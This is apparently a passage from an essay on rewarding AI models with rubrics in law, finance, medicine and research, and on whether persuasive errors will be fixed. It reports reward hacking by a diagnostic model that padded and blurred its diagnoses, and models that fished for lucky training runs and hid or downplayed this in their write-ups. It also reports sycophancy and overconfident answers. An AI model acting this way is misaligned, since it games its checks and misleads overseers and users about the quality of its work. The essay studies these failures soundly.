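If developers also let an AI write the rubrics, the rubrics may not identify good work. In October 2026, Li and colleagues took a set of high-quality academic papers, removed a section from each, and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of similar length. An AI judge shown both versions chose the AI's over the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the judge was given AI-written rubrics, it scored the AI's version higher every time.

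The rubrics failed because they were checklists of the paper's contents. They rewarded sections that squeezed in a summary of the whole paper, and penalised the expert for deliberately omitting details. A good legal brief also omits things deliberately, since a lawyer may drop weak arguments to protect a strong one.

Li and colleagues then had an AI revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections scored higher than the AI-written ones. On papers not used for the revision, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the experts' sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the AI-written ones. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on the new rubrics beat its original version 16 to 2 in a small blind test. The researchers themselves were the judges, and they read sections written for their own papers.

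The method needs only good examples, not new ratings, and law firms have plenty of old briefs. But it assumes that the expert's version is better. This assumption is reasonable for prize-winning fiction or a well-chosen paper, but less so for strategic advice that sounded wise and may have failed.

### Attempts in finance and medicine

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes a method, developed by researchers at the investment company Vanguard, that is meant to require little of experts' scarce time. Experts grade about 100 reworded search queries and explain their grades. The researchers then turn the explanations into four weighted criteria for an AI judge, such as whether the new query keeps the user's intent and the important names and figures.

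The graded scores distinguish between attempts that a pass-or-fail reward would treat as equal. Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in ten and makes eight attempts at a question. All eight fail 43% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward because every attempt gets the same score. A rubric can separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In Vanguard's experiment, the combined reward varied within 44% of groups of attempts, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and search results improved by up to 6%. However, the experiment used general questions with known answers, and part of the reward came from finding those answers in the search results. Nobody has yet shown that the method improves financial advice.

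In medicine, researchers have tried to reward a model for seeking evidence before it decides. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model list possible diagnoses and request tests to tell them apart. A simulator supplied the test results. In the opening round, a correct diagnosis earned 1 point if it was alone on the list, 0.73 if it came first of three and 0.06 if it came last of three.

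The model cheated in two ways. It added rare diseases to every list in case one was right, and it gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The formula did little to discourage padding, since adding a fourth disease lowered the reward for a correct first choice by only about 0.01. Hua and colleagues added a penalty of 0.3 for cheating. To detect vagueness, they checked whether a diagnosis also matched the similar but wrong diseases that doctors had considered in the original case. This check works only when someone has already established the right diagnosis.

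*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* tested whether a model would learn to ask enough questions if rewarded only for its final decision. The patients were simulated, the model lost 0.03 points for each question, and the researchers could calculate the best possible strategy. In a task about chest and abdominal pain, training raised the average score from 0.251 to 0.285. But the number of questions per patient fell from 2.5 to 1.8, while the best strategy was to ask about 3.9. The model's score on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098.

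Only two of the 60 test patients in that task were high-risk, so the fall could be due to chance. But the same thing happened in a prescription-renewal task with seven high-risk patients. After training on outcomes, a model that had first learned from good examples rose from 0.318 to 0.431 overall but fell from 0.195 to 0.032 on high-risk patients. Asking fewer questions was an easy way to raise the average because most patients were not in danger.

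Extra credit for informative questions helped with the pain cases, but the researchers had to tune it for each task. In a dosing task, too much credit led the model to ask 4.1 questions when about three were best. The researchers also warn that a model able to exploit a clean automatic verifier may also exploit a learned reward model. Replacing approval with a fixed check therefore removes the raters' weaknesses from the reward, but the model can still exploit flaws in the check.

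### Where experts are wrong or divided

A rubric can make a model more thorough than any single expert, because the model can learn from the criteria of hundreds of experts and doesn't tire. But a rubric can't correct the experts' mistakes. If a trial later discredits a treatment, a rubric written beforehand will have rewarded answers that recommended it and penalized answers that rightly questioned it.

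A model that scores higher than experts on their own rubric hasn't necessarily surpassed them. Li and colleagues scored their model on a scale where the human original counts as 10. It scored 11.3 and 10.4 on the two sets of rubrics used in training, but 9.6 on a third set kept out of training.

When experts disagree, a rubric can give no guidance on the question that matters most. Suppose ten lawyers write criteria for advice to a client who might settle. Five would add 6 points for recommending a settlement and five would subtract 6. The average weight is zero, so the reward depends only on the points they agree on, such as explaining the costs of a trial. The model learns to write a thorough memo but doesn't learn when to recommend settling. If the developer consults only five of the ten, the model may learn their view and present it as the consensus.

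### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Rubrics might matter less if models could learn good judgment from checkable tasks and apply it elsewhere. Mathematics in 2026 shows how far checkable rewards can take a model. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody had to rely on how convincing the proof sounded.

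AI research allows a closer comparison, because only some of it has a clear score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat the existing record.

The same model did badly when it had to find a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

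Both models presented their results as better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that a useless method would look good by chance. Fable 5 described this as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Most of the statements in the write-ups were true, so a reader would have had to examine the experiments to find the problem.

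In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had subject experts grade an AI agent's research. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested promising ideas on tiny datasets, dropped them within hours and presented the weak negative results as findings. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results.

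The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers is a very small sample. Still, AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the work and never recommended acceptance. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats when it should have redesigned the study. This reflects poorly on the agent's judgment but is fairly encouraging for the use of AI graders, which recognised poor research that the agent couldn't fix.

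Newer models still fall short in ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on the rubrics. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in a November test, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard for an employee either.

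Yet AI already seems to be greatly speeding up research. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated progress at Anthropic in 2026 and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of this acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

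These findings are consistent if people choose the questions and AI does much of the work that has a clear test. A law firm might benefit similarly from an AI that finds cases and checks quotations while a partner decides what to argue. But the studies don't measure transfer directly, because they compared tasks, not ways of training. To measure it, a developer could give one of two identical models extra training on mathematics and code, then ask experts to grade legal or medical work from both without knowing which model produced it.

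### A product fault or a growing danger

People who accept this evidence can still disagree about where it leads. One view is that persuasive errors are a product fault that companies will fix for ordinary commercial reasons. On this view, customers will prefer tools that don't embarrass them in court, lawsuits will make errors expensive, and better graders will remove errors from training.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Google has released models that guess far less than their rivals. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that hallucination and sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. In Mahmoud's experiment, a better grader greatly reduced the exploitation and stopped it from growing.

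Each of these forces works only if somebody notices the error. Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery because it was crude. A client who never learns that a memo missed the best defence won't sue or switch products. And in Naveed and Fain's experiment, people were less satisfied with the more accurate assistant. New releases can also get worse in some ways. A month after Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up factual claims slightly more often. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

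In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, argued that machine learning makes it much easier to achieve goals we can measure than goals we can't. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. He thought people would notice the difference for a while and improve their measures. But as AI systems took over more complicated work, people would become less able to tell whether the measures still tracked what they cared about. On this view, errors that persuade evaluators go uncorrected, and they matter more as AI takes on work that nobody can check.

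A calculation with invented numbers shows why the same record could seem to support both views. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 persuasive, and each round of correction removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the persuasive ones. After two rounds, about one obvious error and 16 persuasive ones are left. The total has fallen by 83%, a large improvement in the product. But about 95% of the remaining errors are persuasive, and if people now use the model for ten times as much work, they encounter 162 persuasive errors instead of 20.

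The main question is how well correction works on persuasive errors. If better graders removed 50% of them in each round, only five would remain, and the growth in use would matter much less. Christiano's argument holds only if this rate stays low or falls as the work gets harder. The rejected AI papers are slight evidence against his argument, because both the AI reviewers and the authors saw through them. Epoch's experiment is slight evidence for it, because the misleading write-ups came from stronger models than those in Wen's experiment and took close inspection to expose.

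Researchers could measure the false positive rate with questions whose answers are known but hidden from the evaluators, such as whether a treatment worked in a trial whose results are not yet public. Lawyers, doctors or scientists would judge answers from each new generation of models, with help from the best AI critics. A false positive rate that held steady or fell as models improved would favour the product-fault view. Christiano's view would gain support if experts accepted a growing share of the models' errors while the models made fewer of them.

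Firms could run a cheaper version on real work by comparing ordinary reviews with occasional deep audits. If the number of errors fell at the same rate in both, persuasive errors would be getting corrected too. If ordinary reviews found fewer errors while audits found as many as before, the product would only look fixed. The product-fault view would also gain a lot of support if a court made a provider pay for an error only an expert could find, or if buyers paid more for a model that was less pleasant but more often right.
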